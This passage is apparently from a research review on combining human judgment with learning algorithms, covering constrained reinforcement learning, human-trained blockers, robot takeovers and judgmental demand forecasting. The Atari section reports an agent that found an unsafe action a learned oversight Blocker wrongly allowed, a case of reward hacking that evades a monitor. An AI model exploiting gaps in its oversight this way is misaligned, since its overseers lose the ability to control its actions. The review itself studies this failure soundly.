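Designers usually get such behaviour by subtracting penalties from the reward:

$$R'=R-w_1 I_{\text{not looking}}-w_2 I_{\text{in lava}}-w_3 I_{\text{no energy}} .$$

Each $I$ is 1 while the character does the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise. The designer has to choose weights high enough that the character follows the requirements but low enough that it still pursues the goal. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it, in every combination. This took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three.

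When looking at the marker was the only requirement, every run met it and many also reached the goal well, because looking at something hardly interferes with walking. Avoiding lava interferes much more. Only two of the 49 runs with both requirements met them and navigated well, and none of the 343 runs with all three did. As in the earlier example of fast and careful actions, the right penalty can easily fall between the values on a grid.

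Roy and colleagues instead use the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalties automatically during training. They changed it in three ways so that a designer could use it. First, they made every cost an indicator like those above, so each limit is a rate. With other kinds of cost, researchers have had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn what range of limits makes sense.

They also normalised the multipliers, so that these and the weight on the main reward always add up to one:

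$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_0=1-\sum_k\lambda_k .$$

Training adjusts the numbers $z_k$, while $a_0$ reserves a share for the reward. Without normalisation, the multiplier on an unmet limit can grow until the changes to the policy are large enough to ruin it. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by imposing an impossible limit, that the character never touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replacing it with a feasible one. Performance collapsed with ordinary multipliers, but training stayed stable with normalised ones.

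Normalising leaves the main reward with almost no weight while the agent is still breaking limits. Given five limits at once (the original three, a speed limit and a limit on time spent off the ground), the character learned to obey them but not to reach the goal. The third change, the bootstrap constraint, makes success a requirement, in this case reaching the goal in 99% of episodes. The multiplier on that requirement also replaces the main reward's weight whenever the multiplier is larger. With this change, the character met all five limits and reached the goal. In a much larger world with buildings, tunnels and jump-pads, it met four limits after up to 50 million steps of training.

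The comparison with hand-set penalties is slightly uneven because each search run lasted 3 million steps, while each run with five limits lasted 10 million. But the largest search used about a billion steps in total and found nothing. A designer who knows the rate they want is better off stating it than guessing a penalty.

That result doesn't show whether limits work better than corrections, because nobody corrected the character. Roy and colleagues say their method avoids constant human feedback, but they compared it with reward tuning, which also starts from a general requirement. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which includes this work, concludes that no method of specifying rewards suits every application.

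### When some of the rules are wrong

The researchers chose the character's requirements themselves, so the requirements could not be wrong. Real experts are often unsure how to turn what they know into a rule. For example, research on film recommendation suggests that people value variety, but a rule for variety might require three genres in the last five films or four in the last ten.

Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, let the expert supply several versions and leave the choice to the algorithm. Their constraints list which actions the system may take in each situation, so they apply to every case and not just to an average. The algorithm trains a separate learner under each rule, and can include one under no rule at all. Before each episode, it picks the learner with the highest value of

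$$\hat\mu_k+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the learner's average return so far, $n_k$ is the number of episodes it has controlled and $t$ is the number of episodes overall. The second term favours learners with few episodes behind them, so that one bad start doesn't rule out a good rule. The constant $c$ sets how strong that effect is. Learners also share their experience, which makes it cheaper to train many of them.

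The algorithm drops a rule once that rule's learner has stopped changing and another learner has a higher average, but only if a less restrictive rule remains that permits everything the dropped one did. The best policy therefore stays available even if the algorithm drops a good rule by mistake.

Mu and colleagues tested learning with rules on four simulators, with 7 to 13 rules each. The gain was largest in tutoring, where the system chose among 51 exercises and the rules differed on which skills to master first. There, learning without rules took more than 20 times as many episodes to reach 90% of the best return as learning with them. It took 2.7 times as many in a spacecraft-landing game with four actions and 1.5 times as many in film recommendation with five genres. Rules help more when there are more actions to explore.

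The tests also included bad rules. In tutoring, the strictest set of prerequisites led to fast learning when used alone, but performance levelled off well below the best. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the rules came from the best policies for other groups of patients, and all were wrong for the new group. The algorithm discarded them and approached the performance of unrestricted learning sooner than an earlier method that never eliminates a learner.

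However, the algorithm evaluates every rule by the reward, so it suits only rules that are meant to increase the reward. The cap on refunds has the opposite purpose. An assistant without it would earn higher satisfaction scores, so the algorithm would drop the cap as a bad rule.

### Blocking mistakes one at a time

People may recognise violations of a rule they can't write down. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games and block any action about to cause a "catastrophe". The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The person replaced each blocked action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

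After about four and a half hours, the researchers used the record of blocked and permitted actions to train a second network, the Blocker, which took over blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker learned a general rule from corrections of single actions, much as a reward model does from preference labels.

Without oversight, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Blocker prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Pong, it also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder, but oversight still reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50.

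Saunders and colleagues also tried agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even in games where the penalty was larger than anything they could gain. In Pong, the network gradually lost what it had learned about the penalty for entering the forbidden zone once the agent stopped going there. Blocking also prevents the first catastrophe, which multipliers can't do because they rise only after the agent has broken the limit.

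In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, apparently because the Blocker did not detect the danger there. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

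This shows how far errors in corrections can spread. A person mislabelled some frames, and the Blocker generalised from them. The agent tried actions at random and repeated whatever scored well, so it was in effect searching for actions the Blocker wrongly allowed. The problem was easy to fix, but only after the deaths had revealed it.

Human labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues calculate the time a person needs as

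$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations for each catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which makes a little over four hours. But catastrophes become rarer as an agent learns to avoid them. With an agent that already attempted only one in 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to find every ledge it could fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

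In Pong, a programmer could have written the same rule in a line or two of code. Human blocking makes more sense when nobody can write the rule, but the catastrophes in those cases are also varied, so the Blocker needs more examples of them.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

Robots in recent studies learn a task in tens of thousands of steps, so a person can supervise all of training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, which several later studies use as their baseline. An operator first records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. These examples train a detector that rewards the robot for completing the task. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.

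During training, the operator watches and takes control when the robot gets stuck or is heading toward failure. The system saves the operator's actions in both the demonstration data and the general experience data, but saves the robot's own actions only in the latter. Training uses both datasets to increase the reward, so the robot doesn't simply copy its operator. Takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer as the robot improves.

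The researchers used the system on seven tasks, including fitting parts to a motherboard and assembling a shelf. They found that short, specific corrections worked best. If the operator keeps taking over for long stretches and finishing the job, the robot overestimates its chances of success, and training can become unstable. One task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, was unsuitable for corrections, so the researchers gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead.

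In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much human effort such training takes. They trained one robot arm on five tasks, separately with HIL-SERL and with their own system, in which software provides most of the help. They tested each trained policy in 60 attempts per task.

| Task | HIL-SERL: success | HIL-SERL: steps under human control | UniIntervene++: success | UniIntervene++: steps under human control |
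|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring transfer | 83.3% | 39.2% | 88.3% | 0.3% |
| Tube insertion | 85.0% | 39.7% | 91.7% | 2.6% |
| USB insertion | 90.0% | 51.7% | 96.7% | 1.0% |
| Whiteboard wiping | 85.0% | 63.1% | 86.7% | 0.01% |
| Towel folding | 75.0% | 76.6% | 85.0% | 0% |
| Average | 83.7% | 54.0% | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Training with UniIntervene++ took from 29 minutes for USB insertion to 131 minutes for ring transfer. The training budgets were matched, so HIL-SERL presumably ran for equally long. If it did, its operator steered the robot for about 15 minutes during USB insertion and 51 minutes during ring transfer, and had to watch it the rest of the time. That is far less than the months that Saunders and colleagues feared, though the robot learned only one task per session.

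UniIntervene++ intervened in 56% of steps, so the robot needed as much help as before. Some of this help steered the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration. The rest came from a program that uses the estimated positions of the objects to combine standard movements into a plan for the task. When Lin and colleagues removed each kind of help in turn on two of the tasks, success fell to zero on both without the program and to about half without the path correction. Software that could repeatedly apply knowledge of the whole task replaced nearly all of the operator's judgments about single moments. Like a constraint, a plan covers every attempt, although it is not a limit.

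How much a robot gains from takeovers also depends on how it learns from them. *Res-HIL* (2026) used takeovers to improve a robot's existing policy, and after ten minutes of further training the robot succeeded 92% of the time at a cable-handling task. HIL-SERL never solved either of the study's two cable tasks. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) supplemented takeovers with preference information about segments of behaviour. On an assembly task, the hardest of five, its method reached 62.5% success after 122 minutes, compared with 10% for HIL-SERL after 140. Training time averaged 63 minutes over the five tasks, compared with 81 for HIL-SERL. A weak result from corrections may therefore be due more to the learning method than to the operator's knowledge.

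Larger projects mix several kinds of guidance. *π*0.6* (2025) trained a general-purpose robot model on demonstrations, its own attempts and expert takeovers. This more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed in a given time on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. Because the three kinds of data were used together, these results don't show how much of the gain came from the takeovers.

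Takeovers become impractical with many robots, because each robot needs someone ready to correct it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used human demonstrations and corrections only to get started. After that, operators reset the equipment and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt, searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what the robots did next in those attempts. With 96 robots sharing their experience, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of attempts on robots that had not supplied training data.

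The operators' later judgments, each a yes or no about a whole attempt, contained much less information than a takeover. They were enough because a successful robot had already shown what to do. This works when success is easy to recognise and some of the robots achieve it.

### Six kinds of feedback on the same tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* comes closest to directly testing the two routes. It applied six kinds of feedback to ten simulated tasks, including walking, driving and moving an object with a robot arm. The researchers artificially generated the feedback an ideal person would have given, using the known true reward in each simulation or agents already trained on it.

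A rating was a score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour up to 50 steps long, and a comparison was a choice of the better of two stretches. For a correction, an expert agent started from the same position as the original stretch and did better. Demonstrations showed expert behaviour that was not tied to any particular mistake. For descriptions, the researchers grouped similar moments of behaviour and gave each group its average true reward. The sixth kind, a descriptive preference, was a choice of the better of two groups. For each kind, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 items, then trained a new agent on that model's scores.

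The two kinds of feedback about groups generally gave the best results, with exceptions such as a swimming task in which demonstrations worked best. Descriptions were also less affected when the researchers added random errors, while reward models trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate error sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. The researchers suspect that it made the reward model rely less on nearly equal pairs.

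Judgments about classes of behaviour thus did better than judgments about single outputs, which supports using human judgment as a training constraint. But the test gave descriptions an advantage. Each description supplied a reward value that was correct on average for individual moments, whereas a comparison showed only which of two 50-step stretches was better overall. No person could assign accurate rewards to 10,000 groups of joint positions and speeds, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect in practice. The descriptions also served only as evidence about the reward, not as binding limits.

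Giving every method the same number of items doesn't equalise human effort, because a correction might take an operator ten seconds and a comparison two. The added errors were random and centred on zero, so the experiment tested the effect of noise but not of bias.

Combining all six kinds did not reliably help. An average of the six reward models matched the best single model on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the typical single model and sometimes did worse.

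### Constrained training in 2026

Researchers have meanwhile begun applying methods for enforcing stated limits to larger models. Girgis and colleagues first tried their method of rescaling the reward and each constraint separately on a small grid with lava and a battery that runs down. The agent was allowed to touch lava or run low on power at most 1% of the time. With the usual rescaling, it became overcautious and hardly used this allowance. With separate rescaling, both rates rose towards the limit the designer had set.

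They then trained a model with three billion parameters to drive in simulated traffic. The model had already learned from recorded driving, and the new training required it to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable surface and go in the right direction, each 99% of the time. The benchmark includes real scenes from recorded traffic and synthetic scenes that test whether the model can recover from an unfamiliar position. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and a serious violation in a scene reduces that scene's score to zero.

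| Further training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Fixed weights chosen from the model's earlier behaviour | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Reward of zero after any serious violation | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Limits, with an older Lagrangian method | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Limits, with the new method | 0.774 | 0.516 |

The two rows with fixed weights also use separate rescaling. Every row without adjustable limits shows worse results than no further training. Training worked poorly even when the reward penalized violations as severely as the benchmark did. Girgis and colleagues explain that when any violation removes the whole reward, the reward doesn't show which requirement the model broke or whether it is improving on the others.

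The model scored higher with the limits but did not fully meet them. It stayed on the drivable surface in 92.8% of real test scenes, up from 78.9% but short of the required 99%, and in 83.0% of synthetic scenes. It avoided causing collisions in 95.7% of real scenes and 85.3% of synthetic ones. The method also worked on language models solving school mathematics problems, where it limited how many correct answers they could lose in exchange for being briefer.

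### Simulated judges and undisputed rules

These experiments provide much more evidence about efficiency than about bias. In most of them, the stated rule was correct because the researchers had invented it, as with the rule forbidding lava, and no customer was worse off if a figure of 1% should have been 2%. Mu and colleagues did test wrong rules, but these came from published findings, automatic procedures and other agents' policies. The usual size of experts' own errors is still unknown.

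Violations were also easy to count because the simulator stores the lava's location. The shop's owner, by contrast, needs a person or another model to decide whether "we'll see what we can do" promises a refund.

In the experiments that involved people, the participants were few and expert. Two of the researchers did the blocking in the Atari study, and robot operators are skilled at the task they supervise. A robot's reward can expose a bad correction, because whether a plug is in its socket doesn't depend on what the operator believes. Sales forecasts can eventually be checked against actual sales in a similar way, but the people adjusting them have opinions, incentives and private information that a simulated judge lacks.

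## Experiments with human forecasters and judges

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with simple formulas since the 1950s. Dawes (1979) reviewed this work in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* and concluded that people know which facts matter for a prediction and in which direction each one points, but are poor at combining them. If so, a firm should ask its experts for general statements about what matters and use a formula to combine the facts.

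### Choosing the facts and adding them up

One of the data sets covers 90 first-year psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois. Each had scores on ten measures, including aptitude tests, college grades and ratings by peers. Another 80 Illinois students looked at these scores and predicted each person's first-year grades. Formulas also predicted these grades by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results.

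| Source of the predictions | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Student judges, on average | 0.33 |
| Formulas imitating each judge, on average | 0.50 |
| Formulas with random weights in the right direction, on average | 0.51 |
| Regression, tested on students it was not fitted to | 0.57 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |

To build the random formulas, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan chose only whether each measure should raise or lower the prediction. For example, higher test scores should predict higher grades. They put the measures on a common scale and drew random weights 10,000 times. On average, these formulas predicted much better than the judges, and no judge did better than a formula with equal weights.

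A formula that imitates a judge beats the judge because it applies the same weights every time, which removes noise. But the judges' weights did no better than random weights with the same signs, so apparently the judges' only useful knowledge was whether each measure should raise or lower the prediction.

Getting a measure's direction right matters much more than getting its weight right. Suppose two unrelated measures each have a correlation of 0.4 with grades. Their sum has a correlation of 0.57 with grades. Doubling the weight on one measure lowers this only to 0.54, but reversing its sign lowers it to zero. A person who states directions can therefore be vague about sizes, but a wrong direction distorts the prediction for every student.

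Professionals did little better than students. In a study Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers chose five financial ratios and used them to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better.

Another study comes close to a fair comparison of general and single judgments because the same doctors made both from the same evidence. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula built from the recorded features did predict survival.

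In all these studies, the judges and the formulas used the same facts. Dawes limits the conclusion to such cases, so it doesn't apply to a planner who has just heard something that isn't in the formula's data.

### Asking only for what the algorithm lacks

Suppose the online shop's algorithm predicts from past sales that the shop will sell 100 kettles next week, and the owner knows that a rival has run out of them. The shop could ask the owner for a full forecast of next week's sales, or only for an adjustment to account for the rival's shortage. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed asking for the adjustment and compared the two methods in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. The algorithm uses either answer as an input, so both methods are forms of learned weighting.

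Write next week's sales as $u+v$, where $u$ is the part that follows from the sales records and $v$ is the effect of the rival's shortage. An owner who gives a full forecast has to work out both parts, and makes a random error $e_u$ on the first and $e_v$ on the second. The algorithm knows $u$ and can subtract it, which leaves

$$v+e_u+e_v .$$

If the owner gives only the adjustment, their answer is $v+e_v$. This avoids the first error because the owner no longer has to repeat work that the algorithm does better.

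Suppose that private information typically moves sales by 20 kettles in either direction, that the owner typically misjudges this effect by 10, and that the owner's reading of the sales records is typically off by 20. If the algorithm weights each answer by its reliability, its typical error is 8.9 kettles with the adjustment, 14.9 with the full forecast, and 20 without the owner. The full forecast therefore reduces the error by less than half as much as the adjustment does, although the owner knows the same thing in both cases.

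The advantage shrinks if the owner is also bad at judging the private information. With an error of 20 on that part too, the typical errors are 14.1 and 16.3. The advantage disappears if the owner is perfectly consistent, even if they always forecast 15 kettles too many, because the algorithm can learn to subtract 15. The narrower question therefore reduces errors from noise more than errors from a steady bias. Ibrahim and colleagues proved results of this kind for simplified forecasters, and their experiments with students and online workers supported them.

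Many firms let the person make the final decision instead. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know anything extra. Suppose the owner always orders the midpoint of the two predictions. In the week of the rival's shortage, the owner rightly expects 140 sales, the algorithm predicts 100, and the shop orders 120 kettles. In an ordinary week, the algorithm again predicts 100, the owner guesses 80 for no good reason, and the shop orders 90. The owner trusts the algorithm too much when the private information is valuable and too little when there is none.

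Participants in an online experiment, who predicted demand for 20 products, behaved this way, which raised their errors by 20% to 61%. Telling people which data the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even when they weren't told how it worked. In another experiment, steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information when they departed from the algorithm reduced error by 34%. *A Planner Centric Approach* (Van Hove, 2024) similarly recommends that companies use software that shows planners what drove a forecast before they change it.

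How people react to a forecast also depends on what they think produced it. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that managers respond more strongly to errors by AI systems than to errors by traditional models that perform equally well, making larger adjustments when the AI does badly. None of the extra adjustment reflects private information.

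### Flagging an event and letting the algorithm measure it

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, developed a method called Human-Guided Learning, in which the planner gives no number and says only that something special will happen, such as a promotion. The algorithm estimates how much difference it will make. They compared this method with five other ways of using a planner's judgment.

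| Method | What the person supplies | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct adjustment | A new forecast | It replaces the model's forecast |
| Corrected judgment | A forecast | A formula removes the person's usual error |
| Forecast combination | A forecast | The system averages it with the model's forecast |
| Judgment as a model input | A forecast | The model learns how much weight to give it |
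| Integrative Judgment Learning | An event and its estimated strength | The algorithm turns the estimate into an adjustment |
| Human-Guided Learning | An event | The algorithm estimates the effect and makes the adjustment |

*Human judgment*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, gives a standard way to correct a person's forecasts. The firm compares the person's past forecasts with actual demand and fits a line:

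$$\text{demand}=a_0+a_1\times\text{forecast}+\text{error}.$$

The correction then puts each new forecast through the same line. If a planner always forecasts 25% too high, $a_1$ is 0.8, which removes the bias but not the noise. According to the chapter, planners who know about the correction may try to outsmart it.

*Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), a patent application, describes a similar event-flagging system. The system takes a machine's forecast and a user's report of an event, estimates the event's effect, and adjusts the forecast using that estimate and recent demand. In the shop, sales might have exceeded the algorithm's forecast by 30, 50 and 40 kettles in the last three weeks the owner flagged. The simplest version would add the average, 40, to the forecast for the next flagged week. The owner's judgment would have no effect in weeks with nothing to report, which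 avoids the habit Balakrishnan and colleagues found.

Brau and colleagues tested the methods in a laboratory experiment and a field study. Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than direct adjustment, corrected judgment, forecast combination and judgment as a model input. It performed about as well as Integrative Judgment Learning, and better in some circumstances. The University of Arkansas's Walton College reports that the team analyzed over three million events with a partner firm, and that Human-Guided Learning was often one of the most accurate methods, though not always the best. Van Hove highlights that Integrative Judgment Learning also beat direct adjustment in the laboratory.

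This is good evidence that the same person's knowledge can be more or less useful depending on how a firm collects it. The two leading methods performed almost equally well, which also suggests that planners' estimates of an event's strength added little beyond knowing that it would occur. Similarly, Dawes's judges knew the direction of each measure but gained nothing from choosing their own weights.

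Flags fall between the two routes, because each one is a judgment about a single week, but the algorithm learns the size of the adjustment from all the flagged weeks together. A biased flag can therefore affect other forecasts. *Human judgment* notes that salespeople sometimes inflate forecasts so that the company will make more stock available. A salesperson who adjusts a forecast directly can enter any number, but only that forecast changes. Flags don't let the salesperson choose the number, but they can be used to report events that will not happen. If half the flags are false, the estimated effect of an event might fall from 40 kettles to 20. Each false flag would then inflate the order by less, but the shop would order too few kettles for every real event.

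The method also needs a history of comparable events. If a celebrity recommends the kettle for the first time, the algorithm has no data for estimating the effect, but the owner may have seen how a similar recommendation affected a competitor's toaster.

### When direct adjustment works better

Restricting what people may enter can also make forecasts less accurate. Company records suggest that small adjustments tend to make forecasts worse. *Restrictiveness and Guidance in Support Systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested forbidding them in an experiment on forecasting demand for products with promotions. Accuracy fell under the restriction, which prevented some unnecessary changes but also discouraged useful ones and led people to make others too large.

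Unlike Human-Guided Learning, that restriction limited the size of an adjustment regardless of the person's reason for making it. Someone with a good reason to add five kettles had to add none or too many, whereas a flag would have let them report the reason.

Alvarado Valencia, Barrero and colleagues (2017), in *Expertise, credibility of system forecasts and integration methods in judgmental demand forecasting*, present a stronger case for direct adjustment. They studied 31 experts at four companies and compared direct adjustment with averaging the expert's and the system's forecasts equally, and with divide-and-conquer, which split the judgment into smaller parts. Direct adjustment was more accurate than both methods, and than the system alone, when the forecaster had relatively high expertise and the system's forecasts had low credibility and badly needed correcting. Forecasters with more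 expertise also adjusted more often.

An equal average is bound to suffer under those conditions. However often the expert has been right, it still gives half the weight to a forecast that everyone has reason to distrust. The study therefore doesn't show that direct adjustment beats learned weighting, which could come to rely mostly on the expert. But learning the weight requires past cases, and Dawes notes that regression needs some 15 to 20 observations per factor before it does better than equal weights. A firm with a new product may have too few, and may have to let an experienced planner decide.

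The two findings are compatible with those of Brau and colleagues if direct adjustment is best reserved for cases where a good expert has a bad forecast to correct. Those cases are hard to recognize in advance, because planners who overrate themselves will also think the system needs correcting.

### Testing whether experts know something more

A firm or hospital can check whether its experts know something its algorithms don't by looking at cases the algorithms cannot tell apart. If two patients had identical X-rays and a doctor could reliably say which one was ill, the doctor would have to know something that was not in the X-rays. Identical X-rays are rare, so in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah extended the idea to groups of cases that need not be identical but that a chosen set of algorithms cannot tell apart.

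Let $X$ be the data, $Y$ the outcome and $\mathcal F$ the set of algorithms. A group $S$ qualifies if

$$\bigl|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),Y\mid X\in S)\bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F .$$

The covariance measures how much the algorithm's predictions and the outcome rise and fall together, and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. Within such a group, no algorithm in the set is much help in predicting which cases will turn out positive. The test checks whether the expert's prediction $\hat Y$ still varies with the outcome within the group.

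If it does, a simple line fitted to the expert's predictions within each group improves on every algorithm in the set. Alur and colleagues prove that it lowers the average squared error by at least

$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y\mid X\in S)^2-2\alpha .$$

If the expert's predictions are unrelated to the outcome in a group, the fitted line gives them no weight. An expert can therefore be influential in one group and ignored in another, which a single overall weight would not allow.

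The researchers applied this to eight algorithms from a public competition in reading chest X-rays, all trained on 224,316 images. On 500 new images, the data showed no overall difference between three radiologists and the algorithms in spotting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis in the same 148 patients, some of whom did not have it. The published accuracy rates imply the following counts.

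| | Ill patients identified, of 106 | Healthy patients cleared, of 42 | Correct verdicts, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

"Ill" and "healthy" here refer only to this condition. The radiologists could partly distinguish ill patients from healthy ones where the algorithms could not. But if a hospital had let them overrule the algorithms, it would have gained one correct verdict at best, and with the second radiologist it would have lost nine. The radiologists cleared some healthy patients but also missed some ill ones.

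The radiologists' knowledge is more useful as evidence than as an override. Of the 148 patients, 72% had the condition. The share was 79% among those the first radiologist called positive and 49% among the rest. Using these two percentages as predictions gives an average squared error of 0.187, compared with 0.203 for predicting 72% for everyone and 0.277 for treating the radiologist's verdicts as certain. The gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new patients, because the percentages were calculated from the same patients they were tested on. Still, the example shows that learning how much weight to give an expert's judgments can improve predictions even when the expert's direct corrections achieve almost nothing.

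Results were similar for two of four other conditions, and there were too few data to be sure about the remaining two. In another test, people looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether they had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best-performing group was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph. Their guesses still contained information that no decision tree of up to five levels could extract from those features.

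"No algorithm" always means none of the algorithms the researchers chose. In this study, the radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information about the patients. They read something in the images that the eight algorithms missed, and a better algorithm might find it. The researchers also used the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis. If radiologists tend to misread some pattern, the test would count that shared bias as expertise.

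### Language models that adjust forecasts

Recent systems give the planner's part of the job to a language model and restrict what it can do. In *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026), one model forecasts a series from its own past. A language model then looks at related data, such as the weather or planned promotions, and marks the expected effect of each on a five-step scale from strongly downward to strongly upward. After that, it chooses a number to add to or subtract from the forecast, using the same number for all periods with the same marks.

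Once the outcome is known, the system tries to learn from its error, but the cause can be unclear. If a shop sells more than expected during a promotion on a rainy day, the model may have underestimated the effect of the promotion or overestimated that of the rain. The system therefore generates four alternative sets of marks, works out the adjustment each would have led to, and compares them with the original. It stores the best one if it would have improved the forecast.

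On seven data sets covering electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales, the full system had the lowest errors. Its mean squared error was on average 16.7% lower than that of the strongest rival for each data set. Without stored experience, the marks reduced squared error by 3.4% on the five sets of electricity prices, compared with letting the language model choose a number directly, but increased it for electricity demand and shop sales, where forecasts covered longer periods. For electricity demand, using the marks without stored experience and letting the model choose a number both did worse than leaving the original forecast alone. Kwon and colleagues explain that over a longer period, hours with the same marks can need different adjustments.

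Storing experience could also make forecasts worse. When the system stored only those of the language model's original decisions that had improved a forecast, its squared error on shop sales was 59% higher than with no adjustment. A decision can improve a forecast for the wrong reason, and the model then repeats it in cases where the reason matters. Trying alternative decisions solved the problem in these tests, although Kwon and colleagues caution that even the stored marks may not describe the true effects.

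The alternative is to give the related data directly to the forecasting model. The researchers picked three more tasks on which this made forecasts worse than ignoring the data, and JudgeCast improved the forecasts on those tasks. For Nord Pool and German electricity prices, however, direct use was more accurate than JudgeCast as long as the data were good. The next table shows how shifting one related series by several hours affected the forecast errors for those prices.

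| Shift in one series | Nord Pool prices: direct use | Nord Pool prices: JudgeCast | German prices: direct use | German prices: JudgeCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 19.7 | 73.2 | 158.7 |
| 6 hours | 23.7 | 20.7 | 131.5 | 175.2 |
| 12 hours | 25.0 | 21.5 | 195.9 | 186.0 |

In these two markets, restricting the language model to marks and adjustments discarded a lot of useful detail when the data were correct, especially for German prices. When the data were badly shifted, the restriction limited the damage because the model more often marked the faulty series as having no effect.

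*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the travel company Trip.com has tested with a different set of restrictions. The model can multiply, add to or cap the forecasts for a range of dates, or replace the values on chosen days. It can't alter past sales or the original forecast, and it must record its evidence and confidence for every change.

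The tests used ticket sales on one Chinese air route. During the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, the average error was 263% for the original forecast and 156% for Prophet, a standard forecasting program that had holiday information. The language model reduced the error to 33%. It found the matching holiday in the previous year's lunar calendar and used the sales from those days as its forecast. As in Human-Guided Learning, the judgment was mainly recognizing an event, and the size of the effect came from past data. A simple rule that copied last year's holiday might have done nearly as well, but the study did not test one.

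In a longer test of 126 days, the language model was the most accurate method on all four holidays. But its average error in tickets over the whole period was slightly higher than Prophet's, so it must have done worse on ordinary days. Memory of earlier mistakes reduced the average error from 92.9 to 60.1 in one test week but increased it from 172.0 to 176.2 in the other.

Liao and colleagues did not test a version that could rewrite forecasts freely, so their results don't show whether the restrictions improved accuracy. The restrictions also rule out few forecasts, because the model may replace the value on any day. But they do ensure a record of each change and the reason for it, which a planner can check before ordering stock or setting prices.

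## Company records of adjusted forecasts

Many companies record their software's forecast, the number a planner replaced it with and the actual sales, so researchers can check whether each change made the forecast more accurate. The planners made these changes on the job, where they had deadlines, ambitious colleagues and news from customers. These conditions are hard to recreate in a laboratory.

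### A publisher with 5,902 points of sale

*Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement into statistical demand forecasting* (Baecke, De Baets and Vanderheyden, 2017) used a European magazine publisher's records of adjusted forecasts to compare direct adjustment with learned weighting. De Baets's doctoral thesis, *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting* (2016), describes the study in detail.

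The study compares two ways of using corrections. It calls direct adjustment the "restrictive" model and learned weighting the "integrative" model. Despite these names, neither is a training constraint, because in both cases the expert judges one forecast at a time.

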